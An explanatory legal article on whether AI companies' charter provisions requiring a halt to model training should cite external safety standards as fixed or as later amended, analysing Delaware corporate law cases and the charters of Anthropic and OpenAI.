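# Fixed or Updating References to External AI Standards in Corporate Charter Halt Triggers

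## What a charter halt trigger is and how it can point to an outside standard

A charter halt trigger is a provision in a company's founding legal document that obliges the company to stop specified training of AI systems once a stated condition holds. A drafter can base that condition on a measure already used in the field, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the danger levels that AI developers publish. These measures are set out in documents outside the charter, and the organizations that publish them revise them. The drafter must therefore decide how a later revision affects the company's duty. A static reference adopts the outside standard as it stood on a stated date, while a dynamic reference adopts it as amended from time to time.

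### The charter and how a company changes it

A corporation's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the publicly filed document that creates the corporation and can limit what it may do. Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop Claude and ChatGPT, are both Delaware corporations. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a charter to contain certain items, including the company's name, stock and purpose. The purpose can be any lawful activity, but the statute allows "express limitations". It also allows provisions that limit or regulate the powers of the corporation and its directors, as long as they do not conflict with state law. A halt trigger would be one of these provisions, and a stockholder could ask a Delaware court to enforce it.

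A policy is much easier to change than a charter. Management or the board adopts it, posts it on the company's website, and can replace it a week later without asking the stockholders.

Section 242 of the same Delaware law requires three steps to change the charter. First, the board passes a resolution that sets out the proposed amendment and declares it advisable. Next, the stockholders vote. Approval ordinarily requires a majority of all outstanding shares entitled to vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. A class of stock whose rights the change would harm may get a separate vote. Finally, the company files a certificate of amendment with Delaware's Secretary of State. Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022), the charter of Google's parent company, opens by citing the sections under which the company adopted it and gives the time the new text took effect, 4:01 p.m.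 on June 3, 2022.

A charter can require a larger vote than this. Delaware allows a company to set a higher voting requirement for stockholders or directors on any corporate action, and a smaller vote cannot then repeal that requirement. Anthropic has done this for amendments affecting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect some of its directors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch about the charter as it stood in 2024, reports that any such amendment needed the support of at least 75% of the board as well as a special stockholder vote.

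How hard it is to amend a charter in practice depends on who holds the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a single new share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share, so the founders could pass an ordinary amendment alone once the board had proposed it. The Trust elects a majority of the directors, which gives it a check on what the board proposes, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. At a company with scattered ownership, by contrast, the board would have to persuade thousands of holders to vote for the amendment.

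Charters also change, particularly before a company goes public. Anthropic's first certificate, from 2021, committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but Willison (2026) noticed that later versions use different words. The company amended its certificate again in September 2026. The new founder share also needed stockholders' approval, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* describes the company's request for it.

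### What a trigger could measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers often count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on about 17 trillion tokens would therefore take roughly 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A company can estimate this figure before a training run begins, which is a big practical advantage, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

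A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. It defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for a response when a model reaches them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Essentially, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding it through the steps. The designation called for stronger safeguards, but a charter's halt trigger could use the same threshold to require a halt.

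An evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models and publishes measurements of what they can do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside groups that the company has let in to assess its models and safeguards.

Developers and evaluators do not always agree on whether a model or a company has crossed a threshold, and a recent case at Anthropic shows how small the margin can be. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet it is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings what two would otherwise have brought, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration below a factor of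 two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models, which the policy allows it to consider, and its overall rate of progress.

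If a charter had required a halt at that threshold, billions of dollars of work would have depended on a difference of three hundredths and on the word "expect".

### Four sample clauses

Delaware law lets most charter provisions depend on facts outside the charter, provided the charter makes clear how those facts affect the provisions. The four clauses below do this in different ways. "The Framework" stands for a safety framework that the charter would identify by name, and "the Evaluator" for a named testing organisation.

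1. The fixed-number clause: "The Corporation shall not begin any training run that it expects to use more than 10^26 operations."
2. The dated-version clause: "The Corporation shall stop training any model that reaches the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the Framework, as published on December 1, 2026."
3. The as-amended clause: "The Corporation shall stop training any model that reaches the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the Framework, as amended from time to time." A variant would name a statute in place of the Framework.
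4. The determination clause: "The Corporation shall stop training any model once the Evaluator determines in writing that the model can, without human guidance, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems."

The fixed-number clause cites no outside document, but it takes its threshold of 10^26 operations from California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. Copying the figure into a charter has the same effect as a static reference to the law, because the charter's figure stays the same if the legislature later changes the threshold.

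The dated-version and as-amended clauses differ only in their last few words, and they mean the same thing on the day of filing. Their meanings diverge when the Framework's author publishes a new edition, as authors of such frameworks regularly do. A company with the dated-version clause keeps applying the old text, so it needs to keep a copy. Under the as-amended clause, the new text governs from the day it appears, and the stockholders have no say in the change.

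Under the determination clause, the charter contains the criterion, so nobody can change it without an amendment, and the Evaluator judges whether a particular model meets it. The Evaluator still has some discretion, because the criterion's wording is open to interpretation. "Well-defended" could cover a bank's servers or only a military network, and an Evaluator that must apply the term for twenty years will end up deciding which.

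### The risk of freezing and the risk of following

A frozen definition can stop matching the danger that prompted it. Suppose the drafters worry about models that could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, and they pick 10^26 operations because only models of that size seem likely to manage it. If engineers then find ways to get the same ability out of smaller runs, the company can train a dangerous model without setting off the trigger, which is a missed halt. A false halt occurs when the trigger fires on a model the drafters didn't want to stop, such as a weather forecasting model produced by a very large run. A dated capability threshold can also cause both errors. It can cause a false halt if defences improve so much that the attacks it describes no longer do serious harm, and a missed halt if a new kind of attack appears that its authors never considered.

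A definition that follows amendments carries a different risk, because whoever amends it gains power over the company's obligation. If the charter points to the company's own safety framework, management holds that power. It could cancel a halt without any change to the charter by raising the threshold a week before a model is due to reach it. If a regulator, an evaluator or a rival developer writes the standard, that outsider may loosen, tighten or abandon it for reasons unrelated to the company, perhaps without knowing that a charter depends on it. Either kind of definition can lead to missed halts and false halts, but with a frozen one they come from changes in the world that nobody may have intended, whereas here someone can cause them on purpose.

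Both risks matter much less in an ordinary policy. Management can replace an outdated threshold in an afternoon, and if it abuses that freedom, the company has broken no binding promise. In a charter, an outdated threshold stays in force until the board passes a resolution and the stockholders vote, which at a listed company means preparing proxy materials and calling a meeting. That takes at least weeks, and during a false halt the company's training would stop for all of that time.

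This difficulty probably matters more for missed halts than for false ones. A false halt costs the company money every day, so directors and stockholders have a strong reason to fix it quickly, and a frozen clause that has become too strict will tend to be amended. After a missed halt, training continues and products ship, so they notice no loss. Tightening the trigger would also require stockholders to vote for a restriction they don't currently face, so a clause that has become too lax may stay in the charter indefinitely.

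Yet the same difficulty makes the commitment credible. Investors, employees and governments have more reason to believe a promise if the company's managers cannot withdraw it on their own. A dynamic reference to the company's own framework loses most of this credibility, because the duty to halt sits in the charter but its content sits in a policy, so the commitment is only about as firm as the policy. A static reference keeps the commitment firm, but its content becomes dated. Even then, stockholders can vote to remove a trigger that has fired correctly, and they will most want to do so when it fires. A company that wants its trigger to survive would need to require more than a bare majority for repeal, especially if its own founders hold a bare majority.

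### What the charters of Anthropic and OpenAI contain

Neither company's charter is known to contain a halt trigger or to refer to an outside AI standard, so for now the choice between static and dynamic references is a question of how to design a trigger. The evidence for what the two charters contain is stronger than the evidence for what they omit.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists five charter and bylaw documents that Anthropic filed with its prospectus in October 2026. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This purpose includes no number or threshold. In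 *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts say the company's governance gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

The nearest thing to a capability condition in Anthropic's charter is a notice requirement. The Trust must receive advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a "sufficiently capable" model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which summarizes the charter as it stood before the listing. This provision needs a test of capability, so it raises the same drafting problem as a halt trigger, but it only warns the trustees, who can then act through the directors they elect. The summary mentions no duty to stop training, but this is weak evidence that the charter contains none, because the summary is mainly about who controls the company. Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous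 capabilities are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a policy in the sense used here.

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under conditions negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. According to the California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the company's certificate requires directors to consider only its mission, and no financial interest, when they deal with safety and security. This limits what directors may consider but leaves the decision to them. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, also has a safety committee that can demand mitigation measures, which could include halting a product's release, according to The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). No stated condition requires the committee to use that power,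 and a release comes after the training that a halt trigger is meant to stop.

Despite its name, the OpenAI Charter is a 2018 statement of principles on the company's website, separate from its certificate of incorporation. It includes something like a halt trigger: OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping another project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but it named nobody to estimate the chance. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over the company's restructuring, listed this "stop-and-assist" commitment among the safeguards whose fate was unclear during the negotiations.

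The Delaware conditions later gave the OpenAI Charter some legal weight. Delaware News (2025) reports that the new corporation must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The announcement cites the Charter by web address, without a date, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could change its obligations by editing the page.

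## What Delaware law lets a charter borrow from outside documents

Delaware's general rule on outside sources, section 102(d) of its corporation law, lets a charter provision depend on "facts ascertainable outside such instrument" if the charter sets out "clearly and explicitly" how those facts affect the provision. The law defines "facts" to include, among other things, any event and "a determination or action by any person or body, including the corporation".

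A model reaching a certain level of ability is an event, but it is much less clear whether the text defining that level can also sit outside the charter and change over time. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, has examined a similar question in detail once, in *Seavitt v. N-able, Inc.* Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) held that a charter cannot incorporate the terms of a private contract by referring to it. No court has ruled on a charter that refers to an AI standard, so any answer for halt triggers is an inference from *Seavitt* and related cases.

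### What section 102(d) covers

Some parts of a charter cannot depend on outside facts. They include the company's name, its registered office, the number of shares it may issue, any date on which it will cease to exist, and any limit on its directors' liability for damages. This restriction does not cover provisions that state the company's purposes or limit its powers. A halt trigger would be one of these, so it can depend on outside facts.

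Laster (2023), in *Colon v. Bumble, Inc.*, traces the phrase "facts ascertainable" to a 1974 amendment that let merging companies tie the exchange ratio for their shares to facts outside the merger agreement. The legislature extended the idea to the terms of stock in 1983, and it now applies to most charter provisions.

In *Jackson v. Turnbull* (1994), the directors had set a minimum price for a merger and left a third party to decide whether to pay more. The court held that they had given away a decision the law assigned to them. Laster notes that the legislature responded by changing the merger statute to let a board set the price by reference to outside facts, including a person's determination. Section 102(d) contains the same idea, which suggests that a charter may rely on an outsider's judgment as well as on things like dates and market prices.

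### The N-able decision

The private equity firms Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo controlled SolarWinds when it spun off N-able as a separate listed company in July 2021. Before the spin-off, N-able signed a stockholders agreement that gave the two firms a veto over acquisitions above $150 million, borrowing above $300 million, any sale of the company, and the hiring or firing of its chief executive. The vetoes would last as long as the firms together held 30% of the stock.

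Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, the board manages the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The vetoes were in a stockholders agreement, not the charter, so a stockholder sued to have them struck down. N-able replied that three charter provisions, on board size, filling vacancies and removing directors, were "subject to" that agreement. It argued that these words brought the agreement's terms into the charter, where section 141(a) would permit them.

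Laster found no earlier case that had decided whether a charter can incorporate a private contract by reference, and concluded that it can't. He noted that the statute allows a charter to depend on "facts" but doesn't mention "provisions ascertainable". *Black's Law Dictionary* defines a fact as something that actually exists, or as an event or circumstance as distinct from its legal effect, and a provision as a clause in a statute, contract or other legal instrument. On this view, facts are "specific inputs" to a rule, and the rule itself has to be in the charter. The law on preferred stock is consistent with this. A charter can authorize the board to create new stock and choose its rights, but the board must then file a certificate that lists those rights, rather than just pointing to another document.

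The court was also concerned about public notice. Anyone can get a company's charter from the Secretary of State and see what the company may do and who decides, but a private company need not publish its stockholders agreements. N-able pointed out that stockholders have a legal right to request such documents. Laster answered that a stockholder would first have to suspect that the agreement existed, then keep repeating the request in case the parties had changed it.

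For a dynamic reference, the most important reason is the amendment vote. The Delaware Supreme Court requires companies to follow exactly the steps in section 242 for changing a charter. If a charter incorporates a contract, the parties to the contract can change the charter by changing the contract, and the other stockholders lose their vote. This had more or less happened already at N-able, where the parties amended the agreement within five months of the spin-off and altered the investors' nomination and veto rights.

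Finally, Laster compared charters to legislation. Delaware once created each corporation by a special act of its legislature, and he regards granting a charter as still an exercise of state power, much like passing a statute. The legislature cannot delegate lawmaking to private parties, although it may let an official establish the facts to which a law applies. A statute that incorporated a contract would let the contracting parties rewrite the law. N-able objected that Delaware's limited liability company statute gives effect to private agreements all the time. Laster answered that those agreements never become part of the statute.

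This analogy is probably the weakest of the four reasons, because directors and stockholders write charters and nobody thinks they exercise legislative power when they do. But it is useful for distinguishing a person who finds facts under a rule from one who can change the rule.

The court treated the references to the stockholders agreement as "nullities". It did not limit them to the agreement as it stood on the day of filing, and it did not order N-able to file a copy. If a court treated a halt trigger's reference to an outside standard the same way, the duty to stop would lose the definition it depends on, and training would continue.

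### Outside references that courts have accepted

N-able cited several cases in which Delaware courts had let outside references stand, and the court had to explain why they were different.

In *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech*, a company's bylaws (internal rules that rank below the charter) borrowed the definitions of "affiliate" and "associate" from federal securities law. The dispute was about how much a stockholder had to disclose before nominating directors. *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech, Inc. provides key guidance on advance notice bylaw* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) says the objection to these terms was their breadth, because together they produced an "ill-defined web of disclosure requirements". Nobody objected that the federal definitions could change. Laster acknowledged that the bylaws had technically incorporated an "external and mutable standard", but he saw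 no problem with this because the definition came from a government regulation, which the parties to a private contract could not revise at will.

He compared the borrowed regulation to section 394, which makes the corporation law "and all amendments thereof" part of every Delaware charter, so every Delaware charter already contains a dynamic reference. The comparison gives some support to a halt trigger that follows a public law. But Delaware's legislature enacted section 394 to govern the corporations that exist under its own law. The section doesn't cover statutes passed by Congress or California's legislature, which have no such relationship with a Delaware charter. Nobody in *Kellner* had raised the issue, so a later court need not follow what Laster wrote about it. Stark (2024) is cautious in *Corporate Charters May Not Incorporate Substantive Provisions of Other Agreements by Reference*,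 summarizing the court as having left open the possibility that a charter could borrow a public rule that private parties cannot change.

The charter of Bumble, the dating-app company, gives ten votes per share to any "Principal Stockholder" and one vote per share to everyone else. It takes the definition of that term from a private stockholders agreement, where it means any party to the agreement other than the company. In 2023 Laster upheld this arrangement, which left the founder and the investment firm Blackstone with 92.2% of the votes. A year later, he explained that N-able could not rely on that ruling because who has signed a contract is an ascertainable fact, and Bumble's charter stated exactly what followed from that fact without importing the agreement's obligations.

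N-able had a better precedent in *Bicoastal*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision that upheld the terms of a company's preferred stock. Those terms barred the company from redeeming shares if doing so would violate any covenant in any of its contracts. Laster read this condition as a yes-or-no input, whether the redemption would breach a contract, even though it seems at first to refer to every contract the company would ever sign.

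That explanation is slightly oversimplified. Whether a redemption would breach a contract depends on the contract's terms, and the company could change the answer by signing a new contract. So a large and changing body of private text can affect a charter provision, as long as it does so through a single factual answer. Laster conceded that distinguishing facts from provisions can involve close questions.

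### The case for a wider reading

N-able argued that section 102(d) lets almost any charter term depend on something outside the charter. A lawyer defending an as-amended clause could argue this more strongly than N-able did, because N-able's charter contained little more than the words "subject to" to support the argument.

The argument would start with the statute's definition of facts, which includes an "action by any person or body". Publishing a new edition of a safety framework is an action by a body. The as-amended clause requires the company to stop training a model if it reaches the named threshold in the current edition. Whether the model has reached the threshold is a yes-or-no question, as in *Bicoastal*, and the duty to stop is written in the charter itself. Safety frameworks are also usually public, so stockholders can find them more easily than a private company's contracts.

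The words "including the corporation" help this side even more. The legislature evidently expected that a company's own decisions would sometimes affect how its charter operates, and it did not require a vote each time. If every such effect counted as an amendment, those words would have almost no use. The Delaware Supreme Court has also said, in statements collected in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (Laster, 2026), that the power to write charter provisions is "broadly enabling" and covers "virtually any provision" on a company's governance, unless the provision conflicts with a mandatory law or settled public policy.

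However, a board that determines that a model has reached a threshold in the charter is applying the rule the stockholders approved, while a board that moves the threshold is changing that rule, which requires a vote under section 242. Laster cites an earlier decision that a charter cannot alter the steps in section 242. The legislature lets boards write charter terms without a further vote when they create new stock, but only if the charter authorizes it and the board files the terms publicly. This suggests that the legislature did not mean to give boards a much broader power, with no filing, through the definition of a single word.

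The wider reading fits the wording of section 102(d) at least as well as Laster's does, but it fits the rest of the corporation law less well. A court would probably be most reluctant to adopt it where the board controls the outside text.

### The decision's standing since 2024

N-able declined to appeal, according to *N-able, Inc.*, a case summary by the plaintiff's lawyers at Saxena White. The Delaware Supreme Court has therefore never reviewed the ruling on incorporation by reference, which was made by one trial judge.

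The Supreme Court has since reversed two related decisions by the same judge, *Moelis* and *Wagner*, which had struck down similar stockholders agreements. The plaintiff in *Moelis* sued nearly ten years after the signing. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) explains that the court rejected the claim as too late without deciding whether the agreement was valid. Ervine's *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (2026) describes the same outcome in *Wagner* that May. Both reversals rested on delay, so they don't settle whether a charter can incorporate outside text.

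In *Dollens*, decided in June 2026, Laster sets out the new test for what happens to a defective provision. A corporate act is void, meaning it never had any effect and cannot be rescued, only if the company had no lawful way of reaching the same result. Otherwise it is voidable, so it takes effect unless a court annuls it, and a defence such as unreasonable delay can defeat the challenge. The challenger has to show that no lawful route existed.

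Whether an as-amended clause is void or only voidable would depend on how a court described the company's aim. If the aim was to stop training dangerous models, which a charter can lawfully require, a badly drafted reference would probably make the clause voidable. If the aim was a threshold that changes without a stockholder vote, there may be no lawful way to achieve it, because section 242 is mandatory. A stockholder who had accepted a voidable clause for nine years might be too late to challenge it once the halt was triggered. It is less clear that the delay would prevent the company from raising the defect if someone else sued to enforce the halt.

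*Dollens* also favors halt triggers in general. Some earlier cases had suggested that even a charter could not restrict certain central board powers. That matters here because a ban on training would restrict an AI company's main business. Laster reads the Supreme Court's ruling in *Moelis* as implicitly rejecting that limit on charters.

The opinion cites the N-able decision for its rulings on the investors' vetoes. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) reports that the opinion also identifies several older cases that *Moelis* has displaced. Its list of highlights does not mention incorporation by reference. This is weak evidence that the N-able ruling on that point survives, since a short list could easily omit the topic.

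The legislature has removed the problem N-able was trying to solve. Section 122(18), in force since August 1, 2024, lets a company contract with its stockholders to restrict its own actions or to get someone's consent before acting, despite section 141(a). Hogan Lovells' *Delaware court finds corporate charter cannot incorporate private agreement by reference* suggests that cases with similar facts may now come out differently, while Paul, Weiss considers the ruling on incorporation unaffected. Both can be right, because N-able's investors could now have their vetoes under the contract, but the contract would still not be part of the charter.

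An AI company could use section 122(18) to put a halt duty in a contract with its stockholders, with a definition that follows a framework. But the parties could then cancel the duty among themselves. Under the section, a contract term is also unenforceable if it would be unlawful in a charter, so a challenger might raise the same objections to the contract.

The wording of section 102(d) that Laster quoted in 2024 is unchanged. The most important corporate legislation of 2025, Senate Bill 21, dealt with conflicts of interest and stockholders' demands to inspect company records, according to Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review*. The 2026 amendments changed only sections 242, 275 and 312, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). The change to section 242 settles a question left by *Salama v. Simon* about votes on the number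 of authorized shares, but does not change the ordinary procedure for amending a charter.

### How the four sample clauses would fare

The fixed-number clause is the safest. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is in the charter, where anyone can read it, and changing it takes a stockholder vote. The only outside fact is the number of operations the company expects a training run to use, and Section 102(d) expressly allows a charter to depend on a determination by the corporation. A dishonest estimate would breach the clause but not make it invalid.

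The dated-version clause borrows a definition, which is closer to a provision than to a fact, but most of the concerns in the N-able decision don't apply to it. Nobody can alter the Framework as it stood on December 1, 2026, so nobody can use it to change the charter without a vote. Public notice is still a problem, because the charter on file would be incomplete and the old edition might disappear from its author's website. A strict court could also rely on Laster's statement that the operative provisions of a charter must appear in the charter. The drafter can avoid both problems by copying the definition into the charter word for word. Paul, Weiss similarly advises putting the substantive terms of private agreements in the charter as far as possible.

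The determination clause fits the wording of section 102(d) best, because the charter states the criterion and the Evaluator's written finding is a "determination" by a "person or body". The main risk is vagueness. If the criterion were simply that a model is "dangerous", the Evaluator would in effect be making the rule, and a court might doubt that the charter had explained it "clearly and explicitly". The sample clause is much more specific, although "well-defended" leaves some room for argument.

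With the as-amended clause, one could treat an updated number as a fact and an updated definition as a provision. There is some support for this distinction. A number is a specific input. Bumble's charter calculates some votes by multiplying a holder's units by an "Exchange Rate" defined in a separate agreement, and Laster upheld the formula, though the plaintiff's case rested on other grounds. A charter that required a halt above "the number of operations stated in SB 53, as amended" would look fairly similar.

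But some numbers are measurements and others are rules. METR's calculation that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.97 was a measurement, and its result would be a fact on anyone's definition. The factor of two in Anthropic's policy is a rule. Anthropic could raise it to three, which would have the same effect as rewriting a definition in words. SB 53's figure of 10^26 is also a rule, and it appears in a clause of a statute, which is how Laster's dictionary defines a provision. It would make more sense to distinguish outside sources that report something about a model from those that define what counts as dangerous. A charter can safely follow the reports, but whether it can follow later changes in what counts as dangerous probably depends on who makes them.

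An as-amended clause is most likely to survive if it names a statute, because a statute's text is public and a company cannot amend it alone. That version would probably survive, but the support for it is thin, mainly the comparison with section 394 and a remark on a point that nobody had argued.

A standard published by an evaluator or another developer is harder to classify. The company cannot rewrite it, and stockholders can read it, but its private author can revise it at will, and stockholders have no vote on the revisions. A court might treat an independent evaluator's standard like a regulation, because the evaluator has no obvious reason to help management avoid the halt. But the court might also consider that evaluators depend on developers for access to their models. There is no good way to predict which consideration the court would give more weight.

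The company's own safety framework is the hardest outside document to defend. The N-able ruling does not strictly cover it, because it isn't a contract and has no counterparty or favoured investor with rights under it. But it is worse than N-able's agreement in one respect, because a board can rewrite its own framework alone, while N-able could not change the agreement without its investors. The company would have to rely on the words "including the corporation" in section 102(d). Those words cover a finding by the board that a model has reached a threshold. If they also covered a decision to move the threshold, a company could write "as the board decides from time to time" into most of its charter and rarely need a vote to amend it.

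Winning this argument would do little for someone who wants the halt to bind. A valid reference lets management move the threshold, and an invalid one may leave the company with no duty to stop.

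## How courts read, and limit, references to texts that later change

The dated-version clause and the as-amended clause each specify which edition of the Framework applies. A less careful drafter might write only "the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the Framework". If the Framework's author then publishes a new edition, a court has to decide which edition the charter refers to.

### When the drafter names no version

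Courts interpret a statute's references to other law using a rule of thumb called the reference canon. When a statute cites a particular provision, for example by its section number, courts presume that it adopts the wording in force on the day the citing statute passed. When a statute refers to a general body of law, such as the law of negligence, courts presume that it follows that law as it changes. Clear wording to the contrary overrides either presumption.

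The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hassett v. Welch* (1938) dealt with a specific citation. Section 302(c) of the Revenue Act of 1926 taxed property given away in contemplation of death, and section 302(h) applied that tax to gifts made before or after the Act. On March 2, 1931, the Court reaffirmed that the tax did not cover property given away by people who kept the income from it for life. Congress amended section 302(c) the next day to cover such gifts. The government then tried to tax two transfers from 1920 and 1924, arguing that section 302(h) made the amended wording retroactive, just as it had the original.

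The Court disagreed. It held that section 302(h) had adopted section 302(c) as it read in 1926, and that later additions would be included only by "express intent". Besides this canon, the Court relied on presumptions against retroactive laws and in favor of taxpayers. It acknowledged that New York's highest court had ruled the other way when one section of an act cites another.

*Jam v. International Finance Corp.*, a 2019 U.S. Supreme Court case, dealt with a general reference. Farmers and fishermen in India sued the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to private businesses, over a coal-fired power plant it helped finance. A 1945 statute gives international organizations the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. In 1945 American courts treated foreign governments as almost entirely immune, but a 1976 federal law lets people sue them over their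 commercial activities. The corporation argued for the 1945 level of immunity. The Court held that the statute referred to the law of foreign governments' immunity in general, so the corporation had only the narrower immunity that governments have today. The corporation had therefore lost most of its protection even though Congress had not amended the 1945 statute. Justice Breyer dissented because he thought the statute's purpose mattered more than a canon of interpretation, and he worried that lawsuits would interfere with the work countries had created these organizations to do.

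The canon is a presumption about legislatures, and it need not hold for charters, which Delaware courts read as contracts between the company and its stockholders. Applied mechanically to a charter, it would freeze a bare reference to the Framework, a specific document with a title, but let a reference to "generally accepted safety thresholds for AI" change with the field. Courts instead ask what a reasonable person in the parties' position would have thought the words meant (Laster, 2024, *Salama v. Simon*). An employee who agrees to follow "the staff handbook" expects to follow the current one, and a stockholder who knows that developers keep revising their safety frameworks might read "the Framework" in the same way.

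Even so, a Delaware court would probably read a bare reference as fixed, excluding later editions. Laster reads "explicitly" in section 102(d) as simply the opposite of "implicitly", so the charter itself has to state how an outside fact operates. A clause that doesn't mention later editions leaves their effect to implication. Courts also tend to prefer a reading that keeps a clause valid, and after the N-able decision a fixed reference to a private document is much safer than an updating one.

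Under another contract rule, courts read unclear terms against whoever drafted them, particularly where management wrote the terms and stockholders bought their shares later. This rule would be little help with a halt trigger, because some stockholders would want training to stop, others would want the revenue, and both groups could say they had relied on the charter.

### How a new statute changed an old charter

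*Salama* is about a charter clause whose meaning came to depend on a statute passed five years later. Tilray Brands, a Delaware company that sells cannabis and craft beer, adopted its first charter in 2018. The charter allowed the company to increase its number of authorized shares by the vote of a majority of all outstanding shares. The wording closely followed the sentence in section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's corporation law that lets a company do without separate votes by each class of stock.

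In August 2023 a new section, 242(d), lowered the requirement for listed companies. An increase now passes if it gets more votes for than against, unless the charter "expressly" requires otherwise. Stockholders who don't vote no longer count as voting no. If half the shares are represented at the meeting, 25.1% of all the shares can be enough, and a company with the legal minimum quorum of one third may need only 16.7%.

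Tilray used the new rule in 2024 when it asked its stockholders to raise the limit from about 1.2 billion shares to 1.4 billion. Nabil Salama, a stockholder, sued, arguing that the charter's wording expressly required a majority of all outstanding shares. The company said the wording only removed the class vote. Laster rejected the company's argument that a charter had to name section 242(d) to opt out of it. He found both readings of the wording reasonable, so he turned to evidence outside the text.

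The official synopsis of the 2023 bill said that a "general recitation" of the old voting rule would not be enough. The bar committee that drafted the bill wanted to make increases easier because small investors often don't vote. Companies had also already adopted clauses like Tilray's to make it easier to issue shares, and the plaintiff's reading would have used the clause to block a reform with the same aim. The company won, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in *Salama v. Simon* (2025) for the reasons Laster had given.

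A footnote limits the ruling to clauses that closely track the old statute and predate the new one. If a company adopted Tilray's exact words today, a court might well read them as a deliberate choice of the stricter vote. So the meaning of a charter clause can depend on the law in force when the company adopted it, even if the clause cites no law.

The legislature has since gone further. Baker Donelson's *Delaware's 2026 Amendments to the DGCL, LLC Act, and LP Act* explains that, since August 1, 2026, a charter has had to refer expressly to section 242(d) or set a greater voting requirement to avoid the new rule. Section 242(d) did not exist until 2023, so no charter from 2018 could have referred to it. Laster had criticized this technique in Delaware's trust statutes as a "backdoor way" of making a change retroactive.

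The case matters for the fixed-number clause, which copies its figure of 10^26 operations from California's SB 53. If California raised its figure to 10^27, a company that wanted to keep training could cite *Salama* and argue that its charter had only ever restated California law. That argument is weak because SB 53 sets no default rule for halting training, whereas Section 242(d) displaced Tilray's wording because Delaware's corporation law governs every Delaware charter and sets a default rule for this vote. Still, the drafter could easily add that the figure applies whatever any statute later provides.

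*Salama* also leaves open whether restating a charter could make an old clause count as new. Companies often restate their charters, which means filing the whole text again as a single document. Tilray had amended and restated its charter four times and kept a version of the voting clause each time, yet Laster dated the clause to 2018 without discussing the effect of a restatement. For a bare reference to the Framework, that effect could decide which edition applies. Delaware lets a board restate a charter without a stockholder vote if the restatement changes nothing, so if refiling reset the date, the board could adopt a new threshold by filing the same words again. A court would have good reason to keep to the original date, but a drafter can avoid relying on that by writing the date into the clause.

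### Clauses that follow the law "as it may hereafter be amended"

Many Delaware charters already contain a deliberate dynamic reference. Since 1986, section 102(b)(7) has let a charter protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones. Charters commonly give this protection to the fullest extent that the corporation law allows, as it exists or "may hereafter be amended". If the legislature widens the protection, directors receive the wider protection without a stockholder vote.

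In August 2022 the legislature extended the section to certain senior officers, such as chief executives and finance chiefs. A charter that used the standard wording but named only directors did not protect these officers. Its words about later amendments let the statute change how much protection directors received, but could not extend that protection to anyone else. Hundreds of companies therefore had to ask their stockholders to amend their charters. At Fox and Snap, some investors argued that holders of non-voting stock should get a separate vote on the change. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2024, and Laster notes that it approved of giving weight to forty years of consistent practice.

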